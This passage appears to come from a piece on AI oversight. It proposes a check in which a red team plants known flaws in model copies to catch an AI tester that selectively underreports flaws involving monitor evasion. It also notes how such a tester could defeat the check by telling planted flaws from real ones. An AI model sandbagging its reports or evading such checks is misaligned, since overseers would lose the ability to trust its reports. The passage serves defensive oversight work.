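The engineers in Gujarat suggest a more direct check. Heron's red team could plant 40 known flaws in test copies of the model and mix those copies into the AI tester's ordinary work. If the tester reports 36 of the flaws, the red-teamer would look at what the other four have in common. If they are all obscure, they might just be hard to find. If all four involve getting past a monitor, and the tester finds equally difficult flaws elsewhere, she should stop trusting it when it reports no flaws in a monitor, and attack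 the monitors herself. The check fails if the tester can tell planted flaws from real ones, because it could then work hard only on the planted ones.
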